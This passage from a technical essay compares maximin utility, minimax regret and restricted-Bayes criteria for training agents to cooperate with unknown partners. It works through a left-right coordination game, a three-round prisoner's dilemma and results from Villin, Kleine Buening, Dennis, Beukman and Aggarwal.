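Suppose the maximin game has a value $v$. Let $\pi^*$ be a maximin-utility policy, and let $\beta^*$ be the distribution nature would choose if it had to commit first. By the definition of $\pi^*$, $U(\pi^*, \beta) \ge v$ for every $\beta$. By the definition of $\beta^*$, $U(\pi, \beta^*) \le v$ for every $\pi$. Applying both inequalities to the pair $(\pi^*, \beta^*)$ gives $U(\pi^*, \beta^*) = v$, and three guarantees follow:

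1. **The policy does at least as well under any other distribution.** For every $\beta$, $U(\pi^*, \beta) \ge v = U(\pi^*, \beta^*)$.
2. **The policy is optimal for the worst distribution.** For every $\pi$, $U(\pi, \beta^*) \le v = U(\pi^*, \beta^*)$.
3. **The policy has the best possible worst case.** An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so for every $\pi$,

$$\min_\sigma U(\pi, \sigma) \le U(\pi, \beta^*) \le v \le \min_\sigma U(\pi^*, \sigma).$$

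A pair with the first two properties is an equilibrium, also called a saddle point. Neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

When the distribution moves away from $\beta^*$, the policy's performance either improves or stays the same, although Villin and colleagues write that it "can only improve". The utility of $\pi^*$ is at least $v$ in every scenario, and its average under $\beta^*$ is exactly $v$. Every scenario with positive weight under $\beta^*$ must therefore yield exactly $v$, and only those with zero weight can yield more. When the utility is the same in every scenario, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis call $\pi^*$ an equalising policy.

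Wald gives a way to check a solution, starting from a guessed distribution and a policy that is Bayes-optimal for it. If the policy's worst-case utility equals its average utility under that distribution, the policy is maximin and the distribution is least favourable.

### Solving the left-right game

An agent that goes left with probability $p$ earns $p$ with a left-goer and $0.5(1-p)$ with a right-goer. Raising $p$ helps with left-goers and hurts with right-goers, so the minimum of the two is highest where they are equal:

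$$p = 0.5(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The agent then earns 1/3 with either partner.

If nature commits first to a share $\beta$ of left-goers, going left earns $\beta$ on average and going right earns $0.5(1-\beta)$. The designer will pick whichever is larger, so nature does best by making them equal, which gives $\beta = 1/3$ and again earns the agent 1/3. Since both orders of play give 1/3, that is the value of the game.

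| Policy | With a left-goer | With a right-goer | Worst case | Average under the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Left with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Going right earns half as much as going left when it succeeds, so the agent has to go right twice as often to earn the same with a right-goer as with a left-goer. It therefore goes left only a third of the time.

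The guarantee can lower the average score. If the two kinds of partner are equally common, the maximin agent averages 1/3, while an agent that always goes left averages 1/2. Villin and colleagues recommend maximin utility when the score must never fall below some threshold, and give the example of minimising casualties in surgery. The case for maximin utility is much weaker where an occasional zero does little harm.

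### A best response to the worst distribution can fail

It is tempting to find $\beta^*$ first and then train a policy on it in the ordinary way. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis mention this as one potential solution. In the left-right game, an agent facing $\beta^* = 1/3$ earns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}p + \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0.5(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

whatever $p$ is. Every policy is therefore a best response to the worst distribution, including "always left", whose worst case is 0. A training program that sees only the average under $\beta^*$ has no reason to settle on $p = 1/3$ rather than $p = 1$. This is why Villin and colleagues insist that solving the game "differs fundamentally" from finding a best response to a fixed worst-case prior.

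If we plot average utility against $\beta$, "always left" is a line rising from 0 at $\beta = 0$ to 1 at $\beta = 1$, and "always right" is a line falling from 0.5 to 0. The best attainable utility at each $\beta$ is the higher of the two lines, so it forms a V with its lowest point at $\beta = 1/3$. Both lines pass through that point, but each drops to zero at one end. Choosing "always left" with probability $p$ and "always right" otherwise gives a line with slope $p - 0.5(1-p)$, which is flat only when $p = 1/3$.

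Kleine Buening and colleagues made the same kind of plot, with regret instead of utility, for an agent that faced one of two randomly generated decision processes for five steps. Two different policies were best responses to the worst prior, and each had high regret on one side of it. The minimax policy was a mixture of the two and had the same regret for every prior.

With one focal copy, some deterministic policy is a best response to $\beta^*$. So if the maximin policy has to randomise, there is more than one best response, and training on $\beta^*$ alone can produce one that is not maximin. If there is only one best response, the second guarantee implies that it is the maximin policy.

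The same caution applies to nature's side, because the second guarantee needs a distribution that is both a worst case for $\pi^*$ and nature's best choice when it moves first. Villin and colleagues define $\beta^*$ only as the worst-case prior for $\pi^*$, which isn't quite enough. For example, the agent with $p = 1/3$ earns 1/3 under every distribution, so every distribution is a worst case for it. One of these consists entirely of left-goers, and the agent is far from optimal there because "always left" would earn 1.

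Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the distinction on a larger problem, with an infinite set of possible decision processes, each with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. They trained one policy together with the prior, one as a best response to the worst prior they found and one as a best response to the uniform prior, and evaluated all three on six priors. The policy trained together with the prior was the most robust overall. They could only approximate the minimax solution here, so the three guarantees do not apply to this result.

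### Playing a second round

So far the agent has had no chance to learn anything about its partner. Suppose it plays two rounds with the same partner and sees after the first which way that partner goes. In the second round it can simply copy the partner, which earns 1 with a left-goer and 0.5 with a right-goer. If it goes left in the first round with probability $p$, its expected totals are

$$1 + p \;\text{ with a left-goer,} \qquad 1 - 0.5p \;\text{ with a right-goer.}$$

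The second total never exceeds the first, and it is highest at $p = 0$. The maximin agent therefore goes right first and then copies its partner, which guarantees a total of 1, compared with only 2/3 for two separate one-round games.

The agent no longer needs to randomise, because it can now correct a wrong first guess. In the single round, a coin toss was its only protection against an unknown partner. By comparison, the Bayes-optimal policy for the uniform distribution goes left first. It has a higher average total, 1.25 against 1, but gets only 0.5 with a partner who goes right.

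Nature now has many worst distributions, since any share of left-goers from 0 to 1/3 holds the designer to a total of 1. They are not equally useful for training. If the share is strictly between 0 and 1/3, the best response is to go right and then copy. If it is 0, the agent never meets a left-goer, and going right twice is also a best response. That policy would earn nothing with a left-goer. (Villin and colleagues saw a similar gap in a prisoner's dilemma, where nature settled on a partner who always defects.)

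Another weakness appears in longer games, where maximin can rank a wasteful policy equal to a better one because it compares only their worst-case utility. Over ten rounds, the maximin agent can guarantee 5, which is the most anyone can earn with a right-goer. An agent that goes right once and then copies gets 5 with a right-goer and 9 with a left-goer. An agent that goes right for five rounds before it starts copying gets 5 with both, so it is a maximin policy too. Wald's theory offers a partial remedy. It calls a rule *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in at least one. A designer who keeps only admissible policies would reject the agent that waits five rounds to copy.

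### Partners who make every policy look bad

The best-known objection to maximin utility is that nature may choose scenarios in which the agent's actions make no difference. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn of "absurd solutions" in which nature picks a prior that makes all rewards zero. In the left-right game, for example, if nature always sends the zero-reward partner added earlier, the agent has nothing to learn from. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore worked mainly with regret.

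Villin and colleagues kept utility as an option, partly because computing regret requires a best response for every scenario. Instead, they put a condition on the pool. They call a background population *non-degenerative* if for every scenario $\sigma$ in $\Sigma(\mathcal{B})$ there are two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with

$$U(\pi_1, \sigma) \neq U(\pi_2, \sigma).$$

The lower-scoring policy must then have positive regret, so the agent always has something to gain or lose. They argue that this condition is realistic for cooperative tasks, because the designer can leave out unreasonable partners or choose tasks in which teammates cannot completely cancel the agent's actions. They conclude that no distribution can leave the learner stuck under this condition.

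The condition does rule out a partner with whom every policy scores exactly the same. It says nothing about how large the difference must be, however, or whether a good score is possible. Suppose the left-right pool gains a saboteur, with whom the agent earns 0.01 for going left and 0 for going right. The pool is non-degenerative, because the two actions score differently with every partner. The agent's worst case is now the smallest of $p$, $0.5(1-p)$ and $0.01p$, and the maximin policy solves

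$$0.01p = 0.5(1-p), \qquad p = \tfrac{50}{51} \approx 0.98.$$

The value of the game drops from 1/3 to just under 0.01. Nature puts about 98% of its weight on the saboteur and the rest on right-goers. The new policy earns about 0.0065 more than the old one with the saboteur and about 0.32 less with right-goers. Few designers would want that trade. The learner still has something to learn, so it isn't stuck in Villin and colleagues' sense, but it spends nearly all its training on a partner with whom it can achieve almost nothing.

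The condition also excludes some harmless pools. For example, adding a partner with whom the agent earns 5 whatever it does would make the left-right pool degenerative, although nature would never choose that partner. Nature favours partners with whom even the best policy scores badly, so a designer who wants to keep maximin utility has to check the pool for them.

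## The case for minimising the worst regret

Adding a saboteur, with whom no agent can earn more than 0.01, to the left-right game made the maximin agent go left 98% of the time instead of a third of the time. A designer can avoid this by measuring the agent's regret, which is how much less it earns in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario would. Regret with the saboteur is at most 0.01, so the saboteur hardly affects the choice of policy. A minimax-regret policy makes the highest regret over the scenarios as low as possible, a criterion Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, a year after Wald's book appeared. If that highest regret is $r$, the agent earns at least $U^*(\sigma) - r$ in every scenario $\sigma$, where $U^*(\sigma)$ is the most any policy could earn there. This guaranteed minimum is higher with partners who make high scores possible, whereas a maximin policy guarantees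 the same minimum with everyone.

### The left-right game with regret

An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has regret $1-p$ with a left-goer and $0.5p$ with a right-goer. The larger of the two is lowest where they are equal:

$$1 - p = 0.5p, \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The worst regret is then 1/3. The agent favours left because it loses 1 when it fails to coordinate with a partner who goes left, but only 0.5 when it fails with one who goes right. The maximin agent favours right instead.

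| Policy | Worst utility | Worst regret | Average utility under the uniform distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Left with probability 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Left with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Here the regret agent's average utility and worst utility both fall between those of the maximin agent and the agent trained for the uniform distribution.

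Regret also separates policies that maximin utility ranks as equal. In the ten-round game, one maximin agent goes right once and then copies its partner, and another goes right for five rounds before copying. Both guarantee a total of 5. With a partner that always goes left, the best possible total is 10, so the first agent has a regret of 1 and the second a regret of 5. An agent that goes left in the first round with probability 2/3 and then copies has a worst regret of only 1/3, regardless of the number of rounds, because it can lose reward only in the first round.

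### Partners who drop out and partners who take over

Suppose the designer adds the partner with whom the agent always earns 0. Every policy has zero regret with that partner, so nature, which maximises regret, never picks it. The same is true of a partner with whom the agent earns 5 whatever it does. With the saboteur, the agent earns 0.01 for going left, so regret is $0.01(1-p)$, which is too small to affect the answer. In all three cases $p = 2/3$ is still the solution, and the designer does not need to check first whether the pool is non-degenerative.

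Nature instead chooses scenarios where the agent could do well but doesn't know how. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied a problem with two slot machines and future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The worst prior for each machine's chance of winning was approximately Beta(0.8, 0.8), which is close to uniform but has slightly more weight near 0 and 1. The two machines look identical in advance, so the agent has to spend time finding out which is better.

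Regret has its own weakness, however, because nature now favours partners with whom a lot is at stake. Suppose one left-goer pays 100 for coordinating instead of 1. The agent's regret with that partner is $100(1-p)$, so the solution moves to

$$100(1-p) = 0.5p, \qquad p \approx 0.995,$$

and the agent earns almost nothing with right-goers. The maximin solution doesn't change at all, since nature would never choose such a generous partner. A partner who cooperates only after one arbitrary sequence of moves also produces high regret, although no newcomer could be expected to know the sequence. (ROTATE, a later method that generates partners by regret, tries to keep them competent for this kind of reason.) A designer who uses regret can ignore hopeless partners but still has to look for partners like these.

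### Training with a regret-seeking adversary

Most practical experience with minimax regret comes from single agents in varied environments. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) considers a developer who leaves some features of a training environment open, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and lets a program choose them. A program that chooses at random rarely builds anything resembling a maze, and one that minimises the agent's reward walls off the goal so that no agent can succeed. The paper uses regret to produce environments that are difficult but solvable.

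Their method, PAIRED, needs an estimate of the best possible reward in each environment. It trains a second agent, the antagonist, to supply one. The agent that the developer actually wants is the protagonist. Training repeats these steps:

1. An adversary proposes an environment.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
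4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

When neither agent can reach the goal, both get the same return and the adversary scores zero. It scores well only if the antagonist succeeds where the protagonist fails. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to find harder environments that the antagonist can still solve. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained on random environments or against a reward-minimising adversary.

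Minimax regret also has a provable guarantee for tasks with clear success and failure. Suppose successes give returns between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, failures give returns between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and the gap $S_{\min} - F_{\max}$ is wider than the range within either group. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then any policy that minimises worst-case regret does so too. A policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret below the gap in every scenario, because its return is always in the same group as the best achievable return. A policy that fails somewhere it could have succeeded has regret at least as large as the gap.

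The theorem does not cover the one-shot left-right game, where no policy can coordinate with both kinds of partner. Another problem is that using the antagonist's *best* return can overstate regret when returns depend on luck. If a partner tosses a fair coin, always going left earns 0.5 on average, which no policy can beat, so an agent that does this has no regret. But over several episodes the antagonist's best return will almost certainly be 1, and the estimated regret will be about 0.5. An adversary that chooses partners by this estimate could waste training on unpredictable ones.

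### Where minimax regret stalls

A regret-seeking nature can also keep choosing scenarios where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other. Reaching it earns 1 and going to the wrong end earns −1. The agent's best policy against both is to toss a coin, which gives a regret of 1 in each.

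The training set also contains ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so even an agent that can't solve any of them has a regret of at most 0.9 on each. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the two T-shaped mazes, half the time each, and the agent may never learn to solve the others. The agent already satisfies the minimax-regret criterion, which depends only on the largest regret.

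Partners can cause the same problem. Suppose some partners in the left-right game wear a badge that the agent can see before it moves. They always go left, and the agent gets a reward of 0.3 for coordinating with them. The agent already has an unavoidable regret of 1/3 with partners who wear no badge, so nothing it does with badge-wearers can raise its worst regret. Nature can't increase the agent's regret by sending badge-wearers, so training may never teach the agent to go left when it sees a badge.

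Beukman and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of games:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax-regret game, and note which scenarios nature uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour after every history that can occur in those scenarios.
3. Solve the game again over the remaining scenarios, changing only the agent's behaviour after other histories.
4. Repeat until nature has used every scenario.

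The agent keeps its original worst regret, and at each round its worst regret over the remaining scenarios either falls or stays the same. In the badge example, the agent settles in the first round on going left with probability 2/3 when there is no badge. In the second round only the badge-wearers remain, and the agent learns to always go left with them.

This works because the badge is visible in advance. If the partner revealed it only after the first move, the first round would have fixed that move, and the agent would have to keep it even with badge-wearers. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that their policy is the best for the remaining scenarios only among policies that agree with the earlier rounds. Their training algorithm, ReMiDi, significantly outperformed standard regret-based methods in settings with high unavoidable regret. They call it a proof of concept, and running it until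 nature has used every scenario is infeasible in practice.

### What the benchmark costs

Regret is harder to compute than utility because it requires $U^*(\sigma)$ as well as the agent's own score. The designer therefore has to find a best response to every scenario before training, or estimate one during training. In their cooking experiments, Villin and colleagues trained each best response for 10 million steps. With 11 training scenarios per kitchen, that comes to 110 million steps, nearly three times the 40 million they allowed for the policy itself. In the five-player game with ten background policies, training for 10 million steps on each of the 1,001 distinct scenarios would take about 10 billion steps. Best responses are harder still to find in scenarios with several focal copies, because the policy has to coordinate with itself.

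Villin and colleagues suggest approximating the best responses or using only a sample of the scenarios. The harm from approximation is limited if all the estimates are reasonably good. A trained policy can fall short of $U^*(\sigma)$ but can't exceed it. If every estimate is too low by at most $\varepsilon$, then the policy $\hat\pi$ that minimises the worst estimated regret satisfies

$$\max_\sigma R(\hat\pi, \sigma) \le \min_\pi \max_\sigma R(\pi, \sigma) + \varepsilon.$$

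A single poor estimate of the best achievable return can distort the solution. Suppose the designer believes that the most anyone can earn with a right-goer is 0.2, when it is actually 0.5. The estimated regret with right-goers is then $0.2 - 0.5(1-p)$, and the solution rises from $p = 2/3$ to about 0.87. The agent neglects the partners for whom the designer failed to find a good reply. Villin and colleagues suggest that rough estimates like this may be one reason their regret agent did worse overall than their maximin agent at cooking.

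An older objection applies even when the benchmark is exact. A policy's regret depends on what other policies could have achieved, so adding an option can reverse the ranking of two existing ones. Suppose the left-right agent gets a third action, a shortcut that earns 1.5 with a right-goer but loses 3 with a left-goer because they collide.

| Policy | With a left-goer | With a right-goer | Worst regret without the shortcut | Worst regret with the shortcut |
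|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always the shortcut | −3 | 1.5 | not available | 4 |

Judged by worst regret, "always left" was better than "always right" before the shortcut was added and is worse afterwards, although what each policy earns hasn't changed. Letting the agent randomise doesn't prevent this. The solution changes from going left with probability 2/3 to always going right, even though the agent never takes the shortcut. The maximin agent goes left with probability 1/3 both before and after the change.

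A defender of regret can answer that the shortcut shows a score of 1.5 is possible with right-goers, so scoring zero with one is a bigger failure than it seemed. This is reasonable if the designer cares about missed opportunities. It is less convincing when the benchmark comes from training, because another training run may find a better reply to some partner and reverse the ranking of two finished agents, even though neither has changed.

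### Two kinds of regret under a distribution

When nature draws the scenario from $\beta$, the designer could compare the agent with two different ideals. One knows which scenario nature has drawn. The other knows only $\beta$, as a well-informed designer might. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the shortfall from the first ideal *Bayesian regret*,

$$L(\pi, \beta) = \sum_\sigma \beta(\sigma) \big[ U^*(\sigma) - U(\pi, \sigma) \big],$$

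and the shortfall from the second *Bayes-optimal regret*,

$$R(\pi, \beta) = U^*(\beta) - U(\pi, \beta), \qquad U^*(\beta) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \beta).$$

In the left-right game with equal shares of both partners, an agent that knew its partner would earn 0.75 on average. An agent that knew only the shares would always go left and earn 0.5. The minimax-regret agent earns 5/12, so its Bayesian regret is 1/3 and its Bayes-optimal regret is 1/12. The difference, 1/4, comes from not knowing who the partner is, and no policy can avoid it.

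Bayes-optimal regret can measure the damage from a wrong prior. Suppose a designer trains for equal shares, but only a tenth of the actual partners are left-goers. The agent always goes left and earns 0.1, while the best policy for the true shares earns 0.45, so the agent's Bayes-optimal regret is 0.35.

Bayes-optimal regret doesn't work as the payoff of a game, though. If nature commits first, the designer replies with the best policy for the announced $\beta$, and the regret is zero by definition. If the designer commits first, nature can put all its weight on one scenario. In the left-right game the agent's regret is then $1-p$ or $0.5p$, and the designer can get the larger of the two no lower than 1/3. The two orders of play give 0 and 1/3, so the game has no value. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the game has no value whenever two scenarios have no optimal policy in common.

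The trouble is that $U^*(\beta)$ changes with nature's choice. Mixing left-goers and right-goers makes the agent's task harder, but it makes the informed designer's task equally hard, so nature gains nothing by mixing. Bayesian regret instead compares the agent with an ideal that knows the partner, which earns $\beta + 0.5(1-\beta)$ on average when a share $\beta$ of partners are left-goers. Nature can therefore mix the partners to confuse the agent without lowering the benchmark, and at $\beta = 1/3$ it forces an average regret of 1/3. This value is the same whether the agent or nature chooses first. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this equality for finite sets of decision processes. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extended it to continuous states and actions under extra conditions,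 including that regret is bounded and changes continuously with the environment. They used the result to turn known bounds on regret under a prior into bounds on worst-case regret.

Using Bayesian regret also makes the designer's side of the training no harder. For a fixed $\beta$, the average of $U^*(\sigma)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average utility. Villin and colleagues therefore update the agent the same way in both games. Only nature's update differs, moving towards scenarios with high regret instead of low utility.

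### A three-round prisoner's dilemma

Villin and colleagues compared the criteria in a game small enough to compute everything exactly. Two players play the prisoner's dilemma for three rounds, and each sees what the other did in every earlier round. The table shows each player's reward for a round, with the agent's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
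| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

They wrote the nine training partners by hand:

- One always cooperates, and one always defects.
- Two play tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last move. One starts by cooperating and the other by defecting.
- Two do the opposite of the agent's last move. Again, one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting.
- One cooperates until the agent defects.
- One defects until the agent cooperates.
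- One chooses at random.

Self-play is the tenth scenario. For testing, Villin and colleagues sampled 512 more partners, each close to one of the original nine. A test partner's probability of cooperating could differ from the original's by up to just under 0.25 after any history, so a test version of the constant defector might cooperate almost a quarter of the time.

They trained a policy for each criterion and compared these policies with the population best response, self-play, a random policy and fictitious play, which draws its partners from earlier versions of the agent.

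| Method | Average utility, training | Average utility, test | Worst utility, training | Worst utility, test | Worst regret, training | Worst regret, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 7.96 | 2.26 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 4.35 |
| Population best response | 8.54 | 8.07 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4.97 | 5.63 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 6.33 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 10.56 | 9.96 |
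| Self-play | 7.25 | 6.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 10.19 | 9.65 |
| Random | 7.40 | 7.47 | 1.50 | 2.18 | 5.50 | 5.20 |

On the training partners, each of the first three methods is best at what it optimises. Self-play and fictitious play do worse than choosing at random on every measure. The striking number is the maximin policy's worst regret of 9, which is more than twice the regret policy's. It isn't a training failure, and a calculation by hand gives the same result:

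1. An agent that always defects earns at least 1 per round with anyone, so it guarantees 3. With a constant defector nobody can earn more than 3, so 3 is the value of the maximin game.
2. An agent that cooperates with the constant defector earns 0 in that round instead of 1. To guarantee 3, it must therefore defect in the first round and keep defecting as long as its partner does.
3. When two copies of such an agent meet, both defect in the first round, see the other defect, and continue until the end. Each earns 3.
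4. Two copies that cooperated throughout would earn 12 each. The regret in self-play is 12 − 3 = 9.

Every policy that guarantees 3 must therefore have a worst regret of at least 9. So in this game, Villin and colleagues can't be right about worst-case regret when they suggest that a policy could have equal worst-case utility with "improved worst-case regret and overall performance". They based this on noticing that their maximin policy had not learned what to do when a partner cooperates, since nature kept sending the constant defector. Better behaviour after a partner cooperates would help with some partners. With a constant cooperator, for instance, the agent loses 1 in each round it cooperates. But two copies of a maximin agent never see each other cooperate, so this would not change how they play together.

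Leaving out self-play wouldn't make the suggestion work either. Any maximin agent would earn only 3 with the partner who defects until the agent cooperates. An agent that cooperated once and then defected twice would earn 0 + 5 + 5 = 10 with that partner, so the maximin agent's worst regret would still be at least 7.

The minimax-regret policy guarantees 0.74 points less than the maximin policy's 3, but its worst regret is 5.21 lower and its average score over the training scenarios is 0.54 higher. Maximin makes sense here if scoring below 3 would be a disaster. Otherwise, it gives up a lot to protect against a partner with whom there was little to gain.

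Maximin compares better on the test set, where it had the highest average, 8.34. One likely reason is that the test partners are noisier versions of the training ones. A constant defector who now sometimes cooperates gives a defecting agent a higher payoff, and a policy that cooperates only until its partner defects can lose a cooperative partner after one accidental defection. The maximin policy's worst utility and worst regret stay at exactly 3 and 9 because both come from self-play, which involves no test partner. The minimax-regret policy kept the lowest worst regret on the test set. Since all the test partners are close to the training partners, these results are little evidence of how either policy would cope with a very different one.

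### When an opponent knows the scenario

So far the other players have followed fixed policies. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) apply minimax regret to games in which some of them adapt. In their main example, a Blue team tries to capture a flag that a Red team defends. Red knows where the flag is, but Blue has only a list of possible locations. The flag's location, which they call the *type*, serves as the scenario. The example shows what happens to the criterion when another player can exploit the designer's ignorance, though it isn't ad hoc teamwork, since Blue's members train together and their uncertainty is about an enemy.

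Write $V(\pi_r, \pi_b; \theta)$ for Blue's expected return when the type is $\theta$. Blue's regret is what it loses by not knowing the type, while Red's strategy stays fixed:

$$E(\pi_r, \pi_b; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi_r, \pi'; \theta) - V(\pi_r, \pi_b; \theta).$$

A *minimax-regret equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which Blue's policy minimises its highest regret over all types, given Red's strategy, and Red's strategy minimises Blue's return separately for each type, given Blue's policy. Red therefore tries to lower Blue's return, not to raise its regret.

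If Blue's worst regret is $r$, its average return under any distribution of types is at most $r$ below that of a fully informed Blue team. This is the same guarantee as in the game against nature, but it assumes that Red keeps its strategy. If Red changes its play, both the benchmark and the regret can change.

Aggarwal and How also think that plain minimax regret gives too much weight to rare types. Their *probabilistically robust* version starts from a best-guess distribution and a threshold $\delta$. Nature may choose any distribution that gives a total probability of at most $\delta$ to every set of types that has at most $\delta$ under the best guess. It can move probability freely among the common types. With five types at 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.12 and a threshold of 0.12, nature could put everything on the third type, but no more than 0.12 on either the fourth or the fifth. Aggarwal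 and How prove that such an equilibrium exists when the strategy sets are convex and compact and Blue's return is continuous, concave in Blue's strategy and convex in Red's. They don't claim that it is unique.

The paper illustrates the differences between four criteria with a small game that has three types, A, B and C, with best-guess probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. Blue has five actions: a specialist for each type and two generalists. One generalist has the lowest worst regret over all three types, and the other does better on A and B. The table shows how often Blue plays each action under each criterion, with $\delta = 0.15$ for the criteria that use it.

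| Blue's criterion | Blue's choice |
|---|---|
| Highest average return under the best guess | Specialist for B, always |
| Minimax regret over all types | Specialist for A 39%, specialist for C 39%, first generalist 22% |
| Minimax regret with rare types kept rare | Specialist for A 46%, second generalist 54% |
| Maximin return with rare types kept rare | Specialist for A 8%, second generalist 92% |

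Plain minimax regret plays the specialist for C 39% of the time, although C has a probability of only 5%. Limiting nature removes that specialist. Aggarwal and How averaged the results over all distributions that give C at most 15%. The limited regret criterion had the highest average return, 0.735, compared with 0.696 for the maximin criterion with the same limits on nature. But in the worst of these distributions it returned 0.435, while the maximin criterion returned 0.627. As in the prisoner's dilemma, lowering regret also lowers the worst-case return.

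Red has only one action in this example, so the comparison is between criteria for a game against nature. Aggarwal and How also trained teams for the flag-capturing game. They report that their method's strategies performed much better in the worst case across the hidden types than strategies trained for the best guess.

Their training method only approximates the equilibrium. An exact version for finite games provably reaches an equilibrium after finitely many steps, but it compares Blue with the best policy in the whole game. The practical version saves computation by comparing Blue with the best policy found so far, and the proof doesn't cover this version. Each new policy can raise the benchmark, which also raises the regret of every older policy, much as the shortcut did in the left-right game.

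## The case for limiting what nature may choose

Both worst-case criteria let nature put all its weight on any partner in the pool, however unlikely that partner is. Most designers know more than this assumes. Someone building a kitchen robot may not know what share of cooks will pass it onions, but can be fairly sure that few will keep blocking the plates. The middle position keeps nature as an opponent but restricts its choices, by limiting either the distributions it may pick over a fixed list of partners or which partners can be on the list.

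### A floor under the average

The statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed an early compromise in *The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952). The statistician guesses a prior from past experience and looks for the rule with the lowest average risk under it, but considers only rules whose highest risk is within a chosen distance of the minimax risk. They called the result a restricted Bayes solution. In terms of utility, the designer picks a guess $\beta_0$ and a floor $c$, and solves

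$$\max_\pi \; U(\pi, \beta_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\sigma U(\pi, \sigma) \ge c.$$

In the left-right game with a uniform guess, an agent that goes left with probability $p$ averages $0.25 + 0.25p$. If $p$ is above a third, its worst case is being paired with right-goers, where it gets $0.5(1-p)$. The designer therefore raises $p$ until the worst case drops to the floor $c$, which gives $p = 1 - 2c$.

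| Floor | Probability of going left | Average under the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Raising the guaranteed utility by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.05. The guarantee holds for any partners, so a bad guess about them can lower only the average. The rule also works when one possible partner makes every policy earn 0. No guarantee above 0 is then possible, so the designer gets the best policy for the guess.

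### A ball around a best guess

The designer can instead restrict nature to distributions close to $\beta_0$. Such a set is often called an ambiguity set, and a common choice is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$,

$$\Big\{ \beta : \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_\sigma |\beta(\sigma) - \beta_0(\sigma)| \le \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

A radius of 0 gives the fixed-distribution problem, and a large enough radius gives the unrestricted game. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms permit any radius.

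With a uniform guess in the left-right game, nature can choose any share of left-goers between $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$. An agent that goes left more than a third of the time earns more with left-goers, so nature makes them as rare as it can. Always going left is still the best reply if more than a third of partners are left-goers, which is true for any radius $\varepsilon$ below 1/6.

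| Radius | Possible share of left-goers | Probability of going left | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 40–60% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1/6 | 33–67% | anything from 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | 20–80% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0–100% | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The policy is therefore unaffected by nature up to a radius of 1/6, and then jumps directly to the maximin solution. If nature maximises regret instead, the policy jumps at the same radius, but to $p = 2/3$.

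This is closely related to the smooth trade-off in the restricted Bayes rule, though it looks quite different. To enforce the floor, the designer can maximise a weighted sum, $(1-\eta)\,U(\pi, \beta_0) + \eta \min_\sigma U(\pi, \sigma)$. This sum is also the policy's worst-case average when nature chooses a fraction $\eta$ of the draws and the rest come from the guess $\beta_0$. In the left-right game, nature can then produce exactly the distributions in a ball of radius $\eta/2$. At $\eta = 1/3$, every $p$ from a third to 1 gives the same sum, and the floor determines which of them the designer picks.

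Choosing the radius is easier with some data, because the designer can base it on sampling error; without data, there is no such argument for any particular radius. Suppose the designer has watched $n$ partners and half of them went left. The standard error of that share is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so a radius of two standard errors equals 1/6 when $n = 36$. The agent should go left a third of the time if $n$ is smaller than 36, and always if $n$ is larger.

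A limited nature is also much less dangerous when the pool contains a bad partner, such as the saboteur, with whom no agent can earn more than 0.01. If the guess gives saboteurs, left-goers and right-goers a third each, then for radii below about 0.17 the agent goes left at least 98% of the time, because left pays better on average. Between 0.17 and 0.65, it goes left a third of the time, exactly as it would if there were no saboteur. Above 0.65, nature can make 98% of the partners saboteurs, and the agent again goes left 98% of the time to earn a fraction of a point more.

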